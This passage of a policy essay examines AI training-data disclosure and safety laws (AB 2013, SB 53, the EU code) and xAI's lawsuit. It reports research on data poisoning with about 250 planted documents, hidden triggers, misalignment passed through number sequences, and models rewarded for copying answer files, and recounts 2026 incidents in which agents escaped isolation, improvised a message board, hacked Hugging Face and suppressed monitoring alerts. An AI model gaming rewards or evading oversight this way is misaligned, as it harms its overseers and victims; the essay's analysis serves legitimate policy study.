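Training data can also look harmless. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the results without the instruction. The second model gave misaligned answers when questions resembled the format of its training data. This may be because the sequences often included numbers with ugly associations, such as 666.

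*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and then used it to generate number sequences. They discarded every sequence that contained any of 34 suspicious numbers, including 666, 911 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a person reading them would see only numbers. This seems to require that both models start from the same or a very similar base model, so not every dataset of numbers is dangerous, but companies often train new models on the output of their older ones.

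A developer may not know that anything unusual is in its data at all. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to teach a model an unwanted behaviour that a particular phrase would trigger. In a dataset of 250 million documents, that is one in a million. If a company released a random one in every 1,000 of its documents, the chance that the sample contained even one of the 250 would be

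1 − 0.999^250, or about 22 per cent,

and someone would still have to recognise it.

### Learning from rewards

All of these experiments used data that existed before training began, but in reinforcement learning, the model writes much of the text that shapes it during training.

Suppose a developer wants to improve a model's programming. It gives the model a problem and has it make eight attempts. A program runs each attempt and awards 1 point if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. In one common method, the developer then adjusts the model according to how each attempt compares with the rest:

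adjustment = points for the attempt − average points for all attempts at the problem

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt gets +0.75, which makes the model more likely to write something similar, and each failed attempt gets −0.25, which makes the model less likely to write something like that attempt. The developer repeats this with many problems.

Suppose one of the successful attempts solved the problem, while the other found the file containing the expected answers and copied them. The program scores both the same way, so each gets +0.75. If this happens often enough, the model learns to look for the answers. An outsider couldn't discover this from the list of problems and would have to examine the program that awards the points or read the attempts.

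When OpenAI investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, it similarly found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by forbidden means. Cheating may also have wider effects. Betley and colleagues cite later research in which models that learned to exploit flaws in the reward became broadly misaligned, much like the models trained on insecure code.

The model's attempts can also contain far more text than the material a developer collects. For example, 100,000 problems of 200 tokens each total 20 million tokens. If the model makes 64 attempts at each problem and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the attempts total 64 billion tokens, 3,200 times as many. A developer could keep all the attempts and let an auditor search them afterwards, but it could not disclose them before training.

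The original data still matters after reinforcement learning, which strengthens things that a model can already do at least occasionally. A model with no knowledge of virology will therefore have trouble earning rewards on virology tasks. A law could also require developers to describe the tasks they set in reinforcement learning and how they score the results. That would probably reveal more about a model's tendencies than a list of websites, but it would go well beyond what AB 2013 and the EU form require.

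### Documents and tools supplied later

A model can also use information that was never in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Their models, trained on filtered data, answered well when given the relevant summary with each question, as a model that can search the internet might be. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous material, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien has since written that filtering alone does not make models with public weights safe, and worries that companies treat it as if it did.

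This danger is easy to overstate, because someone who can find the right document can read it without a model. The model adds to the danger only if it helps that person understand or apply the document.

Computation at the time of use also makes training-data disclosure less informative about a model's abilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that regulators could once roughly estimate a model's abilities from its pretraining data and computation. That is probably the best argument for judging models by their inputs, but it is weaker now that models also improve by reasoning for longer. A model may solve a problem in ten minutes that it can't solve in ten seconds, and its training-data summary would be the same in both cases.

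### What disclosure would have revealed

The table below shows whether someone could have foreseen each result from the disclosures that California and the EU require, or from complete access to the data.

| Result | AB 2013 summary | EU form | Full access to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering left models ignorant of dangerous biology | Might mention the filter | Covers removal of illegal content, not of dangerous but legal content | Would show what was missing, but not how much the model still knew |
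| One of Anthropic's filters slightly raised the score on dangerous questions | No | No | No |
| Removing viral proteins barely affected predictions for influenza's family | No | No | No |
| Stories about AI behaving well improved a model's choices | Would mention synthetic data | Would also name the models that wrote it | Would show the stories, but not the size of the effect |
| Insecure code led to broad misalignment | No | No | Would show the flaws in the code, but not their effect |
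| Number sequences passed on misalignment | Would mention synthetic data | Would name the model that wrote them | Not from the numbers alone |
| About 250 documents planted a behaviour | No | No | Only if someone knew what to look for |
| Rewards encouraged a model to cheat | No | No | Not without the scoring program and the attempts |

The EU form comes closest to being useful for the number sequences, because their source was more informative than their contents. A reader who knew that they came from a model trained to write insecure code would have reason to worry. But the form's usefulness depends on how precisely a developer identifies its sources, and OpenAI did not name some of Astra's sources.

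Supporters of data transparency could reply that full access would become more valuable as the science improves. Before these experiments, nobody expected insecure code to have such broad effects, but an auditor who found a large collection of it today would know to ask about it. Access also helps produce that science. Tice and colleagues published their models and data so that other researchers could trace behaviour back to particular documents. This is a good argument for giving researchers access to some complete datasets, but that access does not help a member of the public who reads only a summary.

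In every case, researchers found the effect by testing a trained model. Betley and colleagues' main test had only eight questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, but someone had to think of asking them. A company that tested the model only on programming would have found the insecure code and missed its behavior on other subjects.

### Controlling data instead of disclosing it

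Filtering data or restricting access to it can directly change what a model learns, which disclosure cannot do. The filtering experiments therefore support controlling data, although people sometimes cite them in support of disclosure.

Some developers already filter their training data. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was not trained on the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the public version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without many viral proteins. OpenAI has written that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the data for a model whose weights it published. But O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer gave precise details of what it had removed, how, how much, or how well this had worked. Stella Biderman, who worked on the study, told Fortune (2025) that the companies "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you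 anything". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also notes that the documents developers publish with their models often omit how much data was filtered.

A transparency law could require those details. Most would be easy to provide, but the most useful, how well the filter worked, would require testing the model for dangerous knowledge. Developers should not publish a full list of what they removed, since it would show someone who wanted to make a weapon what to read. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the text they filtered out.

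In a 2024 paper, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur proposed controls along the whole supply chain for data. People who publish data would plant unique markers in it to detect unauthorised use. Developers would filter out malicious content and report on their datasets. Companies would protect their data, and the programs that generate it, from theft, and data vendors would have to check who their customers were. The three researchers admitted that data is difficult to control because people can copy it easily and, increasingly, generate it artificially.

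Some biosecurity researchers want to restrict access to the most dangerous biological data, much as laboratories do with dangerous pathogens. The protein experiments partly support this idea. If retraining a model costs less than $80, a lack of data is a much bigger obstacle than a lack of money. But Maiwald and colleagues took their viral proteins from a public database, and nobody can recall data that is already public. Restrictions would do the most good for results that scientists have yet to produce, though they would hinder scientists who need those results for vaccines.

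A developer can also train on dangerous material but confine what the model learns from it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with the research company AE Studio, that adds a removable module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, only the virology module changes. The developer can then delete that module from the public version of the model and keep it in a version for a trusted laboratory. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

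If a model has four modules that can each be present or absent, one training run produces 16 (2^4) versions of the model. All 16 would have the same training-data summary, but only some would contain knowledge of virology.

Neither filtering nor removable modules can separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge when the two are nearly the same. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether someone intends to repair it or exploit it. Controls on data are therefore more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, the first danger for which OpenAI rated a model Critical.

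### What tests can miss

Tests have weaknesses of their own, and some of them are easier to find with access to the data. The best known is contamination, when questions from a test end up in the training data. If a model has memorised the answers to a fraction m of the questions and can really solve a fraction p of the rest, its expected score is

score = m + (1 − m) × p.

A model that can solve 60 per cent of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised a quarter of the test, will score 70 per cent (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6), and a reader cannot tell from the score alone that memorisation added ten points.

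How much contamination matters depends on what the test measures. In a test of a dangerous ability, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. OpenAI suspected this problem with Astra and wrote a second test from newer software flaws. Contamination makes a model look safer than it is in a test of good behaviour, because the model may have learned the approved answers without learning to act on them. Tice and colleagues therefore kept a set of questions for which they wrote no stories.

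Shen and colleagues think that a developer could describe the steps it took to keep test questions out of its training data, but that an outsider would need membership access to check whether a particular question was in the data. No law yet requires such disclosure for generative AI in general, although the EU AI Act's rule that data for high-risk systems be as free of errors as possible might cover it. A disclosure requirement would be a modest and useful addition to a safety law because it would make the results of required tests easier to trust.

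Tests can also miss hidden triggers. Betley and colleagues trained some models to be misaligned only when a particular word or phrase appeared in the user's message. These models would pass any test that did not include it. Someone with the training data might notice the same odd phrase appearing beside bad answers, but if it appeared in only 250 of hundreds of millions of documents, they would need a good idea of where to look.

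Finally, two models can give the same test results for different reasons. In ordinary tests, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data did about as well as models that had been trained on the dangerous biology and then undergone circuit breaking. The researchers then trained both kinds further on harmless Wikipedia articles, as a business might train a model on its own documents. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge, while the others quickly regained it. A tester could discover this difference by retraining the models, but only with access to their weights or a fine-tuning service. A tester who knew which models had never been trained on the material would have had good reason to expect it.

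## Whether safety obligations have changed what developers do

Testing a trained model reveals more about its dangers than a description of its data, but a law that relies on tests works only if companies run them and act on the results. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's safety duties since August. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (February 2026), Senator Wiener said it was too soon to judge his law, but more evidence was available by November.

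*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53's purpose is to produce evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. A fair test of SB 53's first year is therefore how much the state and the public learned because of it.

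### What companies have published

Safety frameworks were common before SB 53 required them, so a framework on a company's website in 2026 is weak evidence that the company published it because of the law.

OpenAI wrote a new document for SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published it in May, four months after the law took effect. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model gets a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own precautions. Kodama and Chen list the same four categories for the EU's code, while SB 53 does not cover manipulation, so OpenAI probably had both laws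 in mind.

That is more specific than SB 53 required, and it made missing tiers easy to notice.

The public knows much less about incident reports. Until California publishes its first annual summary in 2027, outsiders cannot tell whether companies have filed many reports or none.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards for such a model, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place, and accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore the law.

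OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

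OpenAI may well be right about what it originally meant, but it wrote the rule, explained it when it released the model, chose the tests and judged the results. SB 53's requirement to publish and justify material changes to a framework would lose much of its value if a company could avoid it by calling a change a clarification.

The Midas Project complained again in September. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and had not published a risk tier for any of them. Nolan and Forlini found no sections in the system cards corresponding to the framework's four categories. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the May document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulations. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older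 framework, which is the source of Astra's Critical rating. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not cover loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most prominent.

This complaint is easier to check because it depends on what the system cards contain, not on the meaning of an ambiguous sentence. In its published answer, OpenAI does not say whether it assigned the tiers. If it assigned them privately, it may have kept the promise in its framework but failed to meet SB 53's additional requirement to summarise its risk assessments at release. Someone would have to see the company's records to know. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted every missing category separately, for a total of 12 violations.

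The Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI over this, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. His office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting rules. State officials concluded that it did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute mostly supports them:

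| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction, but caused nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt |
| Theft or alteration of model weights that causes death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
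| Deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The state could have argued that the agents deceived OpenAI by improvising a message board and escaping their isolation when they were supposed to work alone. The exception for tests that provoke deception might not have applied, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. OpenAI could have replied that evading a control is different from deceiving the people who run it, and that one agent had called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in written reasoning the company could read.

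If the state had won that argument, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, so the report would have been due on 4 August. It announced the incident publicly on 21 July, two weeks before that deadline.

The 15-day deadline starts at discovery, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report. If it had started with the monitoring alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, four days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

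An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered the break-in. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the final amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Pho reports that Wiener now thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

The EU's rules fit the incident better, because the code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches does not depend on anyone being hurt. If the break-in fell into that category, OpenAI had until 25 July, five days after discovery, to report it. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the EU does not require independent investigations of incidents, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI also published its own account, so the notification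 mattered mainly if it included information missing from the public account.

It is too early to say much about EU enforcement of safety obligations. The Commission's August requests for information went to companies without detailed training-data summaries, and do not show how the Commission will judge a company's safety measures.

A later episode may fit SB 53's deception category better than the break-in did. According to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Because these agents were in use, the exception for tests would be harder to invoke. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that this revealed a materially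 higher catastrophic risk. If OpenAI has filed a report, the public might not know.

GovAI's brief notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. SB 53's reporting rules therefore did not produce the most important evidence of their first year. Singer and colleagues still regard the law as a critical first step, but want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

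### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law. The company had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's request, which was posted on LinkedIn. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's own controls.

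The request implies two gaps in SB 53. First, the law does not require developers to monitor a model while training or testing it. The Legislature's findings, in AGORA's text of the law, describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, which suggests that legislators were mainly thinking of released models. The second gap concerns break-ins, which can be serious even if nobody is hurt.

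OpenAI's definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But the quoted request is for a duty to monitor, and OpenAI was already monitoring in June, when its staff received an alert and carried on. A duty to tell the state about such an alert might have made them look harder. GovAI's brief asks for considerably more than OpenAI did:

- reports of near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use;
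- independent investigations of the most serious cases;
- rules on which records a developer must keep, and better ways to trace an agent to the company running it;
- some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
- plans to fix what went wrong, with someone checking that the company carries them out.

OpenAI had its own reasons to ask for a narrow amendment. It had just rebuilt its monitoring, so the amendment would require little further work from it while binding competitors that had not done the same. According to Engadget, OpenAI also hinted that state laws could become the basis for a national standard. This doesn't make the proposal a bad one, but it suggests that OpenAI changed its position more because of the break-in than because of its experience complying with SB 53.

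### The attorney general sues under older laws

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in, which he called one of 80 known incidents. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit claims that OpenAI's poorly secured and monitored testing created a public nuisance and that the company violated the Unfair Competition Law, which California would probably also use to enforce AB 2013. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53.

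Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could limit the company's conduct in a way that SB 53 does not. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office.

The state found grounds to sue over a dangerous failure without a statute on frontier models, which gives some support to the view that existing law is enough. But the suit came four months after the break-in, and the public knows about many of the underlying events because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. If that is true, general laws on harmful conduct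 work less well without a duty to hand over information.

### What would have happened without the laws

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed parts of Astra's release. According to Constantin, it also began rewriting its safety rules because of the break-in. SB 53 does not require a pause, and the state did not think the company even had to file a report.

These decisions were more likely a response to the events before them. Hugging Face had made the intrusion public, customers had reason to worry about what OpenAI's agents might do to them, and a second incident would have been far more embarrassing than the first. Anthropic reviewed its own test runs soon afterwards, though no new American duty in July required it to. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that both companies have also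 said they will accept outside monitoring. SB 53 does not require that either.

On 4 September, Wiener and his counterparts in New York and Illinois, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, which third parties would verify. The three had written the American safety laws but did not rely on them to slow development. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They added that a pact should not replace legislation.

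Still, the laws may have had effects that are hard to see. SB 53 makes the commitments in a developer's framework binding, so if OpenAI's framework called for a delay at the Critical level, ignoring it would have carried a legal risk that did not exist in 2025. The law also gave safety staff a protected way to raise concerns, and their complaints may have influenced decisions without becoming public. The EU's rules do require developers to reduce systemic risk, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, during OpenAI's difficulties, so timing alone cannot rule out those rules as a cause.

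SB 53 could also have had a harmful effect by giving developers a reason to drop safety commitments. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law made it risky to break such commitments. Anthropic did not cite legal risk as a reason, but a company that removed a promise because the law now enforced it would act at about the same time and might not disclose why.

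Comparing companies that the law covers with similar ones that it does not would help to separate these causes:

effect of the law = change among covered companies − change among other companies

Suppose the share of new models released with a published risk assessment rose from 60 to 90 per cent among developers subject to SB 53's main duties, and from 40 to 65 per cent among developers just below the revenue threshold. The law's apparent effect would be 5 percentage points (30 − 25), and something that affected both groups, such as alarm about the incidents, would explain the other 25. The comparison would be rough because very few companies train frontier models, the largest attract the most publicity, and a small company that expects to grow may comply early.

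Researchers could get more direct evidence by counting the precise, checkable promises in each version of a company's framework and seeing whether the number fell after January 2026. They could also look for changes that cluster around legal deadlines, as the EU training-data summaries did in July, though no similar cluster is visible for safety measures. The best evidence would be what executives wrote to each other when they decided to pause, and Bonta's lawsuit might eventually bring some of that into court.

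So far, the clearest effect of SB 53 is OpenAI's new framework, which has not visibly changed the safety reports it was supposed to govern. The laws have also not visibly affected whether companies train or release a model.

### Checking more than a company's own promises

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor. He said a company can adopt the safety plan it chooses and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Both of his complaints concern promises that OpenAI was free not to make, so a company that promised less would have given him fewer grounds for complaint.

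Independent verification is supposed to let an outsider with access to a company's records establish whether the company kept its promises. If the state also writes minimum standards, the outsider can judge the company against those as well as its own commitments. Singer and colleagues describe "trust but verify" as giving government bodies the power to check companies' claims, but SB 53 provides little of that power.

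The state has now drawn up a plan to change this. Newsom ordered it in September, and the California Government Operations Agency published it on 16 November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Under the plan's central proposal, the state would set baseline standards and independent organisations would test models against them throughout training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that these organisations would turn the standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

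The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and the definition of such an incident would become broader. The shorter deadline would have made little difference to the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI announced the day after it identified its agents, but could have mattered a lot for an incident like the one at Australia's Medicare service, which OpenAI took several weeks to report.

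Officials could also order a company to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The company could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime. All of this needs legislation, and legislators do not return to Sacramento until 7 December.

An auditor could have settled the facts behind several of the year's disputes. It could have asked OpenAI for Astra's risk tiers and quickly learned whether they existed. It could have read the 27 June alert and asked why the test continued. An auditor answering to the state could also have looked beyond the one week in July that OpenAI let its outside investigators examine.

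The case against verification is that nobody yet knows how to measure much of what matters. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a federal proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves, or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. The proposal would have a federal centre develop the methods later, with the companies it would be measuring. The institute also warns that definitions take time. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report.

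An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex could have confirmed that OpenAI ran its indirect tests, but would have had no better way to find out whether the model could work independently for long periods.

Auditors may also be reluctant to upset the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the organisations that investigated the break-in, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. Assigning auditors would reduce that pressure, but not the shortage of people who understand frontier models. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services. An auditor who hopes for a job at a laboratory may be lenient even if the state pays the fee.

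These objections apply much more strongly to asking an auditor to certify that a model is safe than to asking it to establish what a company did. Most of the known failures of 2026 concerned what companies did or failed to do: assessments were missing, staff dismissed an alert, and a government did not hear about an intrusion for weeks. Auditors could catch many of these failures with existing methods if the law let them see the records and choose where to look.

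## Trade secrets, free speech and federal power

In the United States, a court could decide that a state has no right to demand the information these laws require, or the federal government could override the state. AB 2013 has been in litigation for nearly a year, and the outcome could also affect SB 53.

### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI claimed that the law took its property without compensation, forced it to speak and was too vague to follow.

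xAI posted a short summary of its training data the day after it sued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI said that this summary revealed no trade secrets but that full compliance would reveal them. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it until the case ended. To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win.

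Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for central California, refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026. But he agreed that xAI was entitled to sue. California had declined to promise not to enforce the law against the company, so the threat of enforcement was real.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without fair compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. Under federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A recipe can qualify, and so can a list of a company's sources of unusually good data.

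xAI would therefore have to establish that its information is a trade secret and that AB 2013 requires it to publish that information. It may also have to show that it reasonably expected to keep the secret when it developed the information. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the law's retroactive reach could help the company here. AB 2013 covers systems released since the start of 2022, but Newsom signed it in September 2024. A developer that assembled a dataset in 2021 could not have known about the duty, while one that assembles a dataset today does.

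Bernal did not reach that question, because xAI had written mostly about the AI industry in general. xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many companies use overlapping datasets. It did not allege that its own were unique, or much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it had a distinctive way of cleaning them. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had not identified one.

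Other companies' summaries make xAI's claim harder to defend. OpenAI's California statement, for example, names no dataset. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts such statements, xAI will have to explain why the same level of detail would harm it more than its competitors. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that xAI responded on appeal that competitors who learned even some of its data sources could work out what to gather for their own models. That is plausible if xAI has to name a little-known archive it has licensed, but much less so if it can write "publicly available text".

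SB 53 is safer from this claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 has no such provision. Legislators could add one, but a company might then redact the names of its datasets, which copyright owners most want to know. The redactions in SB 53 have a similar drawback, since the state has little power to check whether a company has removed a real secret or an embarrassing test result.

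### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it requires of them. xAI objected that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that its list of twelve items is not exhaustive, so a company cannot know what else to include.

Bernal was not persuaded. In passages quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he conceded that "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear on its own, but pointed out that a precise list follows it. He also noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

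Bernal left two ambiguities in the statute unresolved. It refers in some places to data used to "train" a system and in others to data used in its "development", which may not be the same. It is also unclear whether a company must describe the data behind a system it licensed from someone else. Bernal did not have to decide this because xAI was challenging the law only as applied to itself and had not claimed to have any such systems.

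### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, and companies have some of this protection. How much protection they have depends mainly on whether the speech is commercial. Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also includes some factual information that helps customers decide whether to buy.

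Courts choose among three tests. Two take their names from Supreme Court cases about advertising, *Central Hudson* (1980) and *Zauderer* (1985).

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show | Who favours it for AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it | xAI |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech in general | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, without going further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
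| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden | California and its supporters |

Laws seldom survive strict scrutiny and usually survive *Zauderer*, so the choice of test often decides the case.

Bernal first considered whether the summaries are commercial speech. AB 2013 requires a company to address the public directly instead of reporting to an agency. Under *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on drug prices, such a rule generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal decided that the summaries probably are commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data.

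xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence what its models say, by exposing data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal found that these words came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from the statute or any legislator. Nothing in the law lets the state punish a company for its choice of data.

Of the two tests for commercial speech, he then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*. He thought the summaries might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he hesitated to use *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising.

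Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, argues that this was too strict. It cites a 2019 case about Berkeley, in which the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* applies even when a disclosure is not meant to prevent deception. This is a strong reply because the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind Bernal.

Under *Central Hudson*, the law had to directly advance a substantial state interest. xAI argued that consumers would gain nothing from the summaries. Bernal answered that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use them. But he thought evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use, or that California had demanded more than it needed. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, which was not enough for an injunction.

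The summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could supply some of that evidence, because they are too alike to help a customer choose between the companies. Vague summaries therefore weaken the trade-secret claim against California but strengthen the free-speech claim. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful, but it would also strengthen the trade-secret claim.

xAI's argument about consumers is also awkward for anyone who wants data disclosure instead of safety obligations. The complaint, quoted in the National Law Review, contends that consumers are "far more interested in evaluating how an end-product performs" than in technical details about datasets. If that is true, it is a reason to publish test results.

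### The appeal

xAI appealed in March, and its opening brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law asks for facts about a product and that xAI still had not identified a secret it would have to reveal.

California also had support from groups with different reasons for backing it. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates for free speech, filed a brief on the state's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, is more interested in safety. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) says that removing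 certain training data is probably the best safeguard against AI helping people build chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that without data transparency, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed it. AB 2013 would help only a little, because developers must disclose whether and why they cleaned their data, but not how well the cleaning worked.

Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The concern is reasonable because the law's list of topics is open-ended.

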